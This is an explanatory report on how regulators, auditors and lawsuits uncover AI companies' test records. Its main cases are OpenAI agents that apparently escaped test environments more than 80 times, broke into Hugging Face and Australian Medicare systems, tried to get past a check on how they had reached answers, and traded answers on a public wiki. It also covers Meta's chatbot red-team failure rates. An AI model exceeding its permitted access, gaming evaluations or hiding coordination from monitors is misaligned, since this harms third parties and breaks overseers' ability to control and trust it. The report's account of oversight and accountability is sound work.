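An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that even without a fee, evaluators who want to be invited back still face some pressure.

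In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the industry to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges believes the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

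Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's right to publish addresses part of the criticism. The public would probably notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a damaging report. But Anthropic could still end it, and that possibility might influence what METR writes.

The people who understand these systems well enough to assess them often know each other, so a ban on all personal ties would leave very few evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating staff and having colleagues who aren't embedded review the findings from time to time. Such reviews may be difficult at Anthropic because, Clubic reports, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The restriction protects Anthropic's secrets but keeps out the colleagues best placed to notice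 if the team becomes too sympathetic to the company.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says a team of six is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of established procedure.

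The investigation at OpenAI supports his concern about volume, since three people struggled with the records of a single incident. But METR's lack of legal authority seems a more serious weakness than the size of its team. US regulators station as few as two resident inspectors at a nuclear power plant, but those inspectors have legal authority, and the plant's owner can't make them leave.

### Secrecy and security

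Developers worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets and take them to a competitor, and an evaluator who works on site may overhear things unrelated to the audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators use company devices, take little information off site and wait for a period before joining a rival. With strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

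Working on site can also be more secure than testing remotely. Remote evaluators may need login details that give deep access to a model over the internet, and an attacker could steal these from an evaluator with poor security. An embedded evaluator can examine the same systems on equipment the developer controls.

The legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator's notes may become evidence, and a US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The paper largely accepts this as part of outside scrutiny, but it points out that voluntary audits are unfair to the companies that agree to them, which expose themselves to bad publicity and lawsuits they could avoid by refusing. Companies with the most to hide therefore have the least reason to agree to a voluntary audit.

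### Audit duties in Illinois and California

A legal duty would remove that advantage. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work.

A compliance audit is narrower than an investigation of what a company knows. In the invented coding agent example, the auditor might read the engineer's report of 12 escapes and still conclude that the developer had complied, if neither the law nor the developer's framework required it to publish results from earlier versions. Vague promises, which are common in safety frameworks, would make that conclusion more likely. An annual audit could also miss a model that the company trained, used internally and shelved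 between visits, unless the auditor asked for the model's records.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern auditors. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries.

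That protection would give companies a strong reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from financial auditing and having a nonprofit body oversee auditors under government-approved standards, with the power to revoke their accreditation. An auditor who left out an awkward finding to please a client would then risk losing the right to audit anyone.

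## What can regulators and legislators compel?

A public authority can demand records that a developer would rather keep private, whereas an outside auditor usually sees only what the developer has agreed to show. The authority's tools range from a letter, which the developer may ignore, to a court order, which the developer must obey or appeal.

### Six tools in order of force

| Tool | Who can use it | What triggers it | How a company can resist | What the public sees |
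|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Letter** | Any official or legislator | Nothing formal. A news story is enough. | Decline to answer | Often the letter, less often the reply |
| **Demand to preserve documents** | Anyone who may sue, including a state attorney general | A possible lawsuit | Dispute how much it must keep, though destroying evidence risks penalties in court | Sometimes the demand, not the records |
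| **Binding request for information** | The European Commission or the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A check on compliance, or a study of an industry | Challenge its scope or legality | Usually nothing, unless the authority publishes a summary |
| **Subpoena** | State attorneys general and congressional committees, among others | An investigation within their powers | Claim legal privilege, negotiate a narrower request, or refuse and wait for a court to enforce it | Sometimes the subpoena, rarely the documents |
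| **Inspection** | The European Commission for AI models, or police with a warrant | Doubts about compliance or serious risk, or evidence of a crime | Challenge it in court | Usually nothing at the time |
| **Court order** | A judge | A party's request, backed by law and evidence | Appeal | The order and most filings, though a judge can seal evidence |

The public doesn't always learn more when officials use stronger powers. Officials often publish their letters, which compel nothing, while documents a company hands over under subpoena normally stay in the authority's files. Even the investigation may be secret. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of states, covering subjects from advertising to health data and minors. The states had not announced it, and the Miami Herald relied on an unnamed source to report it.

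A letter requesting information can work if its sender has some other power over the company. The Markup (2025) reported that a California deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI in December 2024 to ask how it would transfer its nonprofit's assets as part of its plan to become a for-profit corporation. The attorney general's office is responsible for protecting charitable assets, so OpenAI had good reason to answer.

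A demand to preserve documents can stop a company from routinely deleting logs, a practice SB 53 allows. Once a company expects a lawsuit, a judge can penalise it for destroying relevant evidence. The demand doesn't itself give the authority access to any documents.

### The letter from 15 states and Alabama's subpoena

On 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including internal reviews of the attack, earlier intrusions by its models, and staff complaints about safeguards (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against anyone at the company for protected whistleblowing.

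The attorneys general relied on public reporting, some of which was incomplete. They wrote that the agents had meant to steal an answer key, but OpenAI later found that most of the agents already had the correct answer and were trying to get past a check on how they had found it. The attorneys general had asked for everything related to the attack, whereas a request limited to the theft of answers might have missed the records that explained it.

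They also asked OpenAI to stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it showed it could run them safely. Stopping the tests would reduce the risk of another escape, but would also prevent the company from learning how dangerous its models were.

Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further on 20 August by ordering OpenAI to produce documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) gave the company 25 days to answer 16 requests. The state wanted to know whether OpenAI had violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer-protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

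The subpoena's instructions are more useful for finding withheld results than its requests. They required OpenAI to supply every earlier version of each document. In the invented case of the coding agent, an investigator could then compare the engineer's report with the managers' memo and see that the memo left out the incomplete summaries. If a document no longer existed, OpenAI had to identify who had destroyed it, when and why. In the invented case, this would cover the crashed runs that a colleague deleted.

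OpenAI could withhold legally privileged documents, such as a lawyer's advice, but had to list each one with its date, author, recipients and subject. The government would then know that a document existed even if it couldn't read it. The person who compiled the response also had to swear that the search was complete and that nobody had concealed or altered anything, so a deliberate omission would put that person at legal risk as well as the company.

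OpenAI could object that the requests were too broad. Alabama asked for "all Documents" relating to the attack and defined "relating to" as relevant in any way. The agents' message board alone had about 1.2 million entries. Companies often negotiate a narrower search in such cases. OpenAI could also argue that a consumer-protection law doesn't cover tests of an unreleased model in California. If the two sides couldn't agree, Alabama would have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

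Alabama told OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. With those names, investigators could interview people who knew what had gone wrong. But the request could also harm those employees, because the company would have to compile a list of its internal critics, some of whom may have expected their complaints to stay confidential. It would be safer for the state to request the complaints first, with the names removed, and let employees choose whether to contact investigators.

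### What California obtained

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said at a conference in September that his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena that month. IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. Both dates may be right, since the state's complaint mentions more than one subpoena.

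California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. Bonta says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described some security incidents in general terms.

The state did learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The count is of little use without the incident records, because an agent that reached one forbidden web page and a swarm that broke into another company might each count as one loss of control. The state needs a description of each incident to compare them with those OpenAI has published.

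The number of communications doesn't show how many victims OpenAI told. A few dozen messages for 80 incidents might mean it didn't tell some victims, but some incidents may have affected only its own systems. In one, agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI infrastructure.

OpenAI disputes the state's portrayal of it as uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that it had "engaged — and will continue to engage — constructively" with the attorney general's office to share information. He pointed to the company's technical report on the attack and the independent report it had commissioned. The company also said it had notified affected organisations.

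Both sides could be describing the same documents. OpenAI has published far more about the Hugging Face attack than most companies would, but the state also asked about the other incidents. Pusateri, as quoted, doesn't address the charge that OpenAI withheld details of those incidents. The company may have had reason to wait, because in October it was still reviewing its models' activity and might not have had a final list, but it could have given the state a provisional list and corrected it later.

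A judge should be able to test the accusation fairly easily by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI sent and the reasons it gave for withholding the rest. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party thinks are true but has yet to prove.

### Why California sued under older laws

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public bodies act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It does not cite SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still support the state's case, because the state can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice was unlawful.

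The older laws probably suit the facts better. To prove a failure to report under SB 53, the state would first have to show that the Hugging Face attack met the act's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can instead argue that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight.

The remedies also differ. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also wants money returned to people and organisations that lost it, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

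The total penalty would depend far more on how a court counted violations than on the figure of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded, the total on the same basis would be about $88 million. Under SB 53, a single violation could cost up to $1 million, but the state would first have to show that the act applied.

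In its nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could reply that the agents broke into specific systems and didn't harm the community as a whole, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. But the state will have a stronger case for a continuing danger if it can show that the 80 incidents had a common cause. To show that, it needs the records it says OpenAI withheld.

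Florida combined these kinds of law before California did, when its Attorney General sued OpenAI in June for deceptive practices and public nuisance over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly caused its users. Florida's case concerns a product people could buy, so the link to consumers is more obvious. California has to connect consumer-protection law to experiments that customers never saw, which makes OpenAI's public promises about those experiments especially important.

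Suing also gives California access to discovery, in which a judge can settle disputes about what OpenAI must hand over. The complaint made the figure of 80 public, although SB 53 keeps companies' own incident reports confidential and the state doesn't normally publish what it receives under a subpoena.

### Powers of the FTC and the European Commission

California's lawsuit and Alabama's subpoena each target only OpenAI. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating the AI industry more widely, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand documents from a company it suspects, and order companies to file reports for a study even if it suspects none of them.

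An industry-wide inquiry can reach companies that have kept their incidents quiet. The FTC could, for example, ask every large developer to list occasions when a model had left its test environment. Standard questions tend to get formulaic answers, though, and the agency would need to follow up on unusual ones. Companies can petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, but the petition normally becomes public, so a company that objects may reveal an investigation the public didn't know about.

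Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its requests more directly. Under the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The Commission has since issued its first binding requests.

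A US attorney general usually has to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. The Commission can itself fine a company for ignoring a request or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the company must go to court to overturn the fine. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the act's other duties for these models, so a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

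If documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Of the powers these authorities have, this is the closest to routine inspection of a frontier model. But the Commission would still need the old test records to find out what an earlier version did.

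The public may not learn much from either process. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and other sensitive information that companies send to the Commission, and the Commission has already declined to say when it received OpenAI's report on the German wiki. The public learned more from California's complaint, even though the state says it received very little.

Criminal investigators have stronger search powers. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to the FBI, according to the attorneys general who wrote to Altman. If the evidence pointed to a crime, the FBI could ask a judge for a warrant and seize records without relying on the company to select them. But a developer might not have committed a crime if its agent did something nobody ordered, and a weak safety test usually isn't a crime on its own.

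### The Australian Medicare case

Regulators and legislators can't issue a subpoena about an incident they don't know has happened. For example, OpenAI's agents gained access to the systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Australian legislators examined the case at a hearing in October.

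California's complaint mentions foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, probably a reference to this case. IBTimes UK reports that the state alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Neither description establishes that agents read individual patients' records. "Non-public data" could mean medical histories or a technical file that the government never meant to publish.

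OpenAI didn't discover what its agents had done until August, so the main problem from 18 June until the discovery was monitoring. The delay then continued until 10 September, which was another 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August the company made the discovery. OpenAI needed some of that time to confirm what had happened and find the right officials, but the government could have begun checking its systems sooner if the company had sent it a short warning on the day of the discovery.

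Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify people, but it can't do that if it hasn't noticed the intrusion. When the intruder is an AI company's system, that company may be the only one with the relevant logs, so it makes sense to also require the company to warn the breached organisation.

In such a case, legislators can publicly ask the company when it discovered the access and who decided when to report it, and ask officials what they did after they received the notice. A subpoena to the company wouldn't show whether the government responded slowly. Questioning is particularly useful for establishing dates, because a witness who can't discuss an unrepaired flaw can usually still say when they learned of it.

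An individual member of Congress cannot compel a company to answer questions. Representative Pat Ryan said OpenAI declined to answer when he asked about other incidents. A committee can issue a subpoena if its members agree, but the company can still fight it. Australian parliamentary committees can also summon witnesses, though they have more difficulty compelling a foreign company's executives who stay abroad.

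People can learn something even from a refusal to answer. After the German wiki became public, Ryan could point out that he had asked about such cases, so OpenAI could no longer say that nobody had raised the subject. His unanswered questions had also given other investigators a reason to look.

### Knowing which record to ask for

Alabama's subpoena shows how much an authority can find without knowing exactly what it is looking for. Several of its requests used phrases from Reuters or OpenAI's blog, including one about agents that had left notes apparently meant for future versions of themselves. Without that earlier reporting, Alabama would probably not have known to ask about the notes. But some of its broader requests covered findings that became public only later.

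Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, for example, asked for all complaints about the safety of model testing. That covered the employees' emails about poor monitoring before The New York Times reported on them around the end of September. The subpoena also covered the Medicare access, because it asked about any unauthorised access to a database. OpenAI had to add documents it found later, so the request would still have applied if the company had discovered the access after 20 August.

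It is less clear whether the requests covered the German wiki, DSEwiki. Anyone can edit it, and OpenAI didn't regard the agents' posts as a security incident, so its lawyers could have concluded in good faith that posting there wasn't "unauthorized access". The request about notes might have applied, but a narrow reading would cover only messages to future versions of the same agent, and the agents on the wiki were exchanging answers with one another. OpenAI could therefore have answered Alabama honestly and still left out thousands of posts.

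An authority that sends requests only to companies already in the news will miss those that have kept quiet, however broadly it words them. When Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, Google already knew that Gemini had broken into three companies, but state officials had no public reason to suspect it.

A company asked to report "misalignment incidents" can decide what counts as one. Authorities can leave less room for interpretation by asking about events that computers record, such as every test in which an agent connected to an unapproved outside address. This request would have covered the wiki, provided that OpenAI hadn't approved the address, and staff could answer it by searching the network logs. The search would also return many harmless connections, so authorities should first ask for a list rather than every transcript.

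A list would also let the authority check whether the company's summaries are accurate. Suppose OpenAI gave California short descriptions of 80 incidents, and eight of them left out something serious. If the state chose 10 incidents at random and obtained the full records, the chance of including at least one of the eight would be about 67%. If it chose 20, the chance would be about 91%. The state couldn't detect incidents missing from the list this way, but it could compare the list with another record, as METR and Redwood did when they checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board.

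The authority then needs people who can understand what it receives. The three investigators from METR and Redwood struggled with the records of the Hugging Face attack, and a lawyer would probably find them even harder. California's attorney general is expanding his office's expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

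Someone inside the company can save investigators much of this work by telling them which test to ask about. When California sued, Bonta's office encouraged anyone with relevant information to contact it.

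## How do lawsuits make test records public?

A lawsuit can bring a company's internal documents into a public courtroom, while the same documents usually stay in a regulator's files if the company hands them over under the regulator's subpoena. In February 2026, a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, heard that a Meta chatbot had failed 66.8% of the company's own tests on child sexual exploitation. The figure came from an internal report that became public only through the trial.

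Few test records become public through lawsuits, because the company must first give a record to its opponent, who must then use it in court, and the company can object at each step.

### From request to production

Suppose the hypothetical coding agent from the first section goes on sale and breaks into a customer's server, and the customer sues the developer. The engineer's report of 12 escapes in 400 runs would be valuable evidence, but the customer doesn't know it exists.

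In discovery, the customer's lawyers can demand categories of documents, such as every record of a test in which the agent left its sandbox. In most US courts, the developer must hand over what is relevant to the dispute, unless the cost of finding it is out of proportion to the case. The developer might object that the report describes an earlier version of the model, which it retrained before the release. The customer would reply that the report shows what the developer knew about the fault. If the lawyers can't agree, a judge decides whether the developer must hand it over.

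The developer can also withhold privileged documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a company seeks or receives legal advice. If the engineer emailed a company lawyer to ask whether the law required the company to report the escapes, the email would probably qualify. Her test report probably wouldn't, even if she sent the lawyer a copy, because she wrote it to tell colleagues how the model behaved. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the customer's lawyers could question her under oath about the 12 runs.

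A related rule protects material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, such as an analysis its lawyers commission after a data breach. Companies can misjudge how far this protection extends, as Capital One did with a consultant's report on its breach.

### Why producing a document doesn't publish it

Producing a document in discovery means giving the other side a copy. The lawyers usually don't file it with the court at that point, so a reporter can't look it up. Judges also commonly issue protective orders, which limit who may read the documents and how they may use them. An order may restrict the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and expert witnesses. A lawyer who passed one to a newspaper could face penalties, and many orders require recipients to return or destroy their copies when the case ends.

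A protective order restricts the people who receive the documents. The developer can still publish its own test report whenever it likes.

The public first gets a chance to see a document when a lawyer attaches it to a court filing. Filings are normally public, but either side can ask the judge to seal one. The judge weighs the public's interest in the evidence against the harm publication could do, for example by revealing a trade secret or a working method of defeating a safeguard. The judge may black out a few lines and release the rest. Journalists can ask the court to unseal a document later, when the reason for secrecy may have weakened.

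At trial, lawyers generally present their evidence in open court, but the audience may hear only a few figures that a witness reads from a long report. Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) covered only what happened in front of the jury. When the jury is out of the room, lawyers often argue about which exhibits it may see.

Most civil cases end before trial, and a settlement can leave a document in the opponent's files for good. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory for $18 billion and stronger child-safety measures, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to WSVN's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. The states avoided waiting years for appeals, but they lost the most direct way to make public any documents they had not yet presented. New Mexico and Florida did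 not join the settlement.

### The messages about Meta's chatbots

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024, and the red-team report is dated 6 June 2025. Discovery therefore gave the state records of products and tests that didn't exist when it sued.

The state made some of the chatbot records public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, describes emails and messages from Meta staff that the state obtained through discovery and attached to a filing. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the company's global safety head, agreed.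 Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the chatbots.

The state alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected his safety staff's recommendations. Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited documents, so the evidence of his views is second-hand, and it is mixed. In February 2024, an employee reported that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting later that month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by "Mark".

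Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking. He correctly pointed out that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users, but he didn't address parental controls. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Meta said it had announced new controls in October and had just paused teenagers' access to its AI characters until the controls were ready. Meta took those steps nearly two years after the March 2024 message, and they don't contradict it.

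These messages show what staff feared and what they believed their managers had decided, but not how often the chatbots misbehaved, which is why the test results mattered.

### What does a 66.8% failure rate mean?

Damon McCoy, a New York University professor, described the red-team report to the jury. The court had accepted him as an expert on social media integrity systems. He had also co-authored an earlier study of Meta's Instagram that came up during the trial, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026).

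Axios reported three failure rates from his testimony:

- 66.8% in scenarios about child sexual exploitation;
- 63.6% in scenarios about sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate;
- 54.8% in scenarios about suicide and self-harm.

A failure appears to mean an answer that broke Meta's own content policies. *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, from McCoy's university, NYU Tandon, describes the results that way. The reported testimony includes few details about how Meta built the tests. It omits the number of prompts, who chose them and how, and the model's version and filters. It also leaves unclear whether Meta counted single answers or whole conversations.

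The percentages imply a minimum size for each test. If 66.8% is a simple share of trials, rounded to one decimal place, the test had at least 184 trials, the smallest number that produces that figure (123 ÷ 184 ≈ 0.668). With 184 trials, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, so the result was not a fluke from a handful of prompts. The other two rates could come from as few as 11 and 31 trials.

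The result is strong evidence that the tested system's safeguards were weak against this kind of prompt, and that someone at Meta knew this by June 2025. But red teamers choose scenarios that are likely to cause trouble, so the 66.8% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversations. Suppose users have a million conversations with a chatbot each day, and 100 of them resemble the test scenarios. If the chatbot fails in 66.8% of those, about 67 conversations go wrong each day, which is 0.0067% of the total but more than 24,000 a year. To estimate the real number, Meta would need to know how often users start such conversations.

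According to NYU Tandon's summary, Meta's chatbots violated policies "up to 67% of the time". The summary mentions internal tests but not red teaming, so a reader could easily conclude that most of a child's conversations with the chatbots would violate those policies.

### Did Meta release the chatbot it tested?

After Axios published the figures, Stone wrote on X that Meta had not launched the product because its red teaming had revealed concerns, and that this was the purpose of testing. McCoy had testified that the document showed how the product performed "when it was deployed".

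Stone and McCoy can't both be right if they meant the same version of the same product, but they may not have. The dispute partly concerns Meta AI Studio, a custom chatbot builder that Meta introduced in July 2024, 11 months before the report. Meta may have tested a new chatbot for a service that was already public. Stone would then be right that nobody outside the company used the new chatbot, but the public ones might have had the same weaknesses. Engineers also sometimes use "deployed" to mean running on internal servers.

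McCoy testified under oath, but he was interpreting a company document and had not worked on the product. Stone spoke for Meta, which knows what it launched, but he made his statement on social media, where no lawyer could cross-examine him. The report's version number and Meta's launch records should resolve the question, and Meta is free to publish both.

If Stone is right, the tests worked as intended, and the 66.8% figure is for a chatbot that no child ever used. It would still have been an undisclosed risk finding, and parents would have had good reason to ask how the chatbots teenagers were already using performed on the same tests.

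### The verdict and the court's orders

Meta's main defence at trial was that it had been open about the risks. Its lawyer, Kevin Huff, said in his opening statement that Meta had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026).

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law, on accusations that included hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation, as PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026) reports. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The count was its estimate of how many under-18s in New Mexico had used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away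 if they had been, and not a tally of failed tests or harmful chats.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. He ruled in August that it had, and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people's mental health. His ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), doesn't cite the red-team report. Its discussion of chatbots refers to testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and teenagers could misuse them. The ruling therefore doesn't show whether the 66.8% figure influenced the outcome.

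Judge Biedscheid rejected an objection that Meta might have raised against the test, finding that the company should have expected malicious and mischievous use of its chatbots. Meta had expressed surprise that users didn't use them as intended, even though it spent much of the case explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools. On that view, a test built from unusual, hostile prompts is relevant to a company's duties even though it is weak evidence about the average conversation.

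The judge ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. Meta must file a compliance report with the court every six months for five years. These reports could inform the public about the chatbots' safeguards, but the order doesn't require Meta to include failure rates, and the judge refused the state's request for an independent monitor.

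Meta said it would appeal (Hay, Knauth and Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). Torrez expected the appeal to take months or even years (KANW, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026). If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during the appeal.

### Allegations and exhibits in cases against OpenAI

The failure rates in the New Mexico case came from a company document that a witness discussed under oath. A complaint, by contrast, opens a lawsuit, usually before discovery has begun, and sets out what the plaintiff intends to prove.

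The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes every other claim "upon information and belief", including the claim that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous. To argue that ChatGPT is unreliable, the state cites a study by broadcasters of chatbots' answers about the news and a review of 47,000 conversations. Neither is an internal OpenAI test. Florida may later find documents that prove what the company knew, but the complaint doesn't show that the state already has them.

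Florida quoted one private record, the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but took the passages from news coverage of another case, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Brockman had to read diary entries aloud to the jury during that trial in May 2026. The quoted passages are about whether OpenAI should become a for-profit company and contain no safety results.

The records that discovery produces depend on what the case is about. Musk's lawsuit was mainly about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business, so Brockman's thoughts about money were plainly relevant, while a failed safety test would have been much less relevant. A family that sues over a suicide after conversations with ChatGPT has far stronger grounds to demand OpenAI's self-harm tests, because it needs to show what the company knew about the danger. If the family says in its complaint that OpenAI ignored such tests,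 that remains an allegation until a document or a witness supports it.

### Delay and selection

Sinha's warning about romantic chatbots took two years to become public, and by then Meta had suspended teenagers' access. The judgment also cites an internal test from June 2019, seven years before the ruling, in which teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers".

The red-team report became public much faster, about eight months after its date, but only because the lawsuit was already well advanced. New Mexico took almost 26 months to get from complaint to trial. If it had sued on the day of the report and moved at the same pace, jurors would have heard the figures in August 2027. A separate New Mexico case against Meta, over Facebook users' privacy, took even longer. The state sued in 2021 and won $25 billion in October 2026, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn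 to New Mexico* (2026).

Lawyers also choose documents to win a case, and a plaintiff has no reason to show the jury a test that the chatbot passed. The company has the whole file and can correct this by putting other documents in evidence, an option that the subject of a leak often lacks. It can also misjudge which documents will help it. Biedscheid took one damaging figure, that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed signs of problematic use in a given week, from a presentation numbered among Meta's own exhibits.

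### Will companies write less down?

Executives who have seen a rival's private diary become evidence may decide to keep fewer records. Staff could discuss a worrying result by phone, or a company could have its lawyers direct the testing and hope that legal privilege covers the results. It could also skip tests that might produce unwelcome results. It is hard to find out how often this happens, because unrecorded conversations leave no documents to obtain in a lawsuit.

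Companies can't avoid or delete all their test records. Engineers can't fix a fault across thousands of transcripts from memory, EU rules require documentation, and destroying evidence carries penalties.

Companies can also use test records to defend themselves. Stone claims that Meta tested a chatbot, disliked the results and cancelled the launch. That is a good defence if it is true, but Meta can prove it only with the red-team report and a record of the decision. A company that avoided testing would have no comparable evidence to show a jury.

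New Mexico won its consumer-protection case against Meta by showing a gap between what the company knew about its platforms and what it told the public. A company can narrow that gap by publishing more or by learning less about the risks of its products. Biedscheid's order requires Meta to show users in the state clearer information about the risks, but it doesn't require any particular chatbot test, so it does little to stop the company from learning less.
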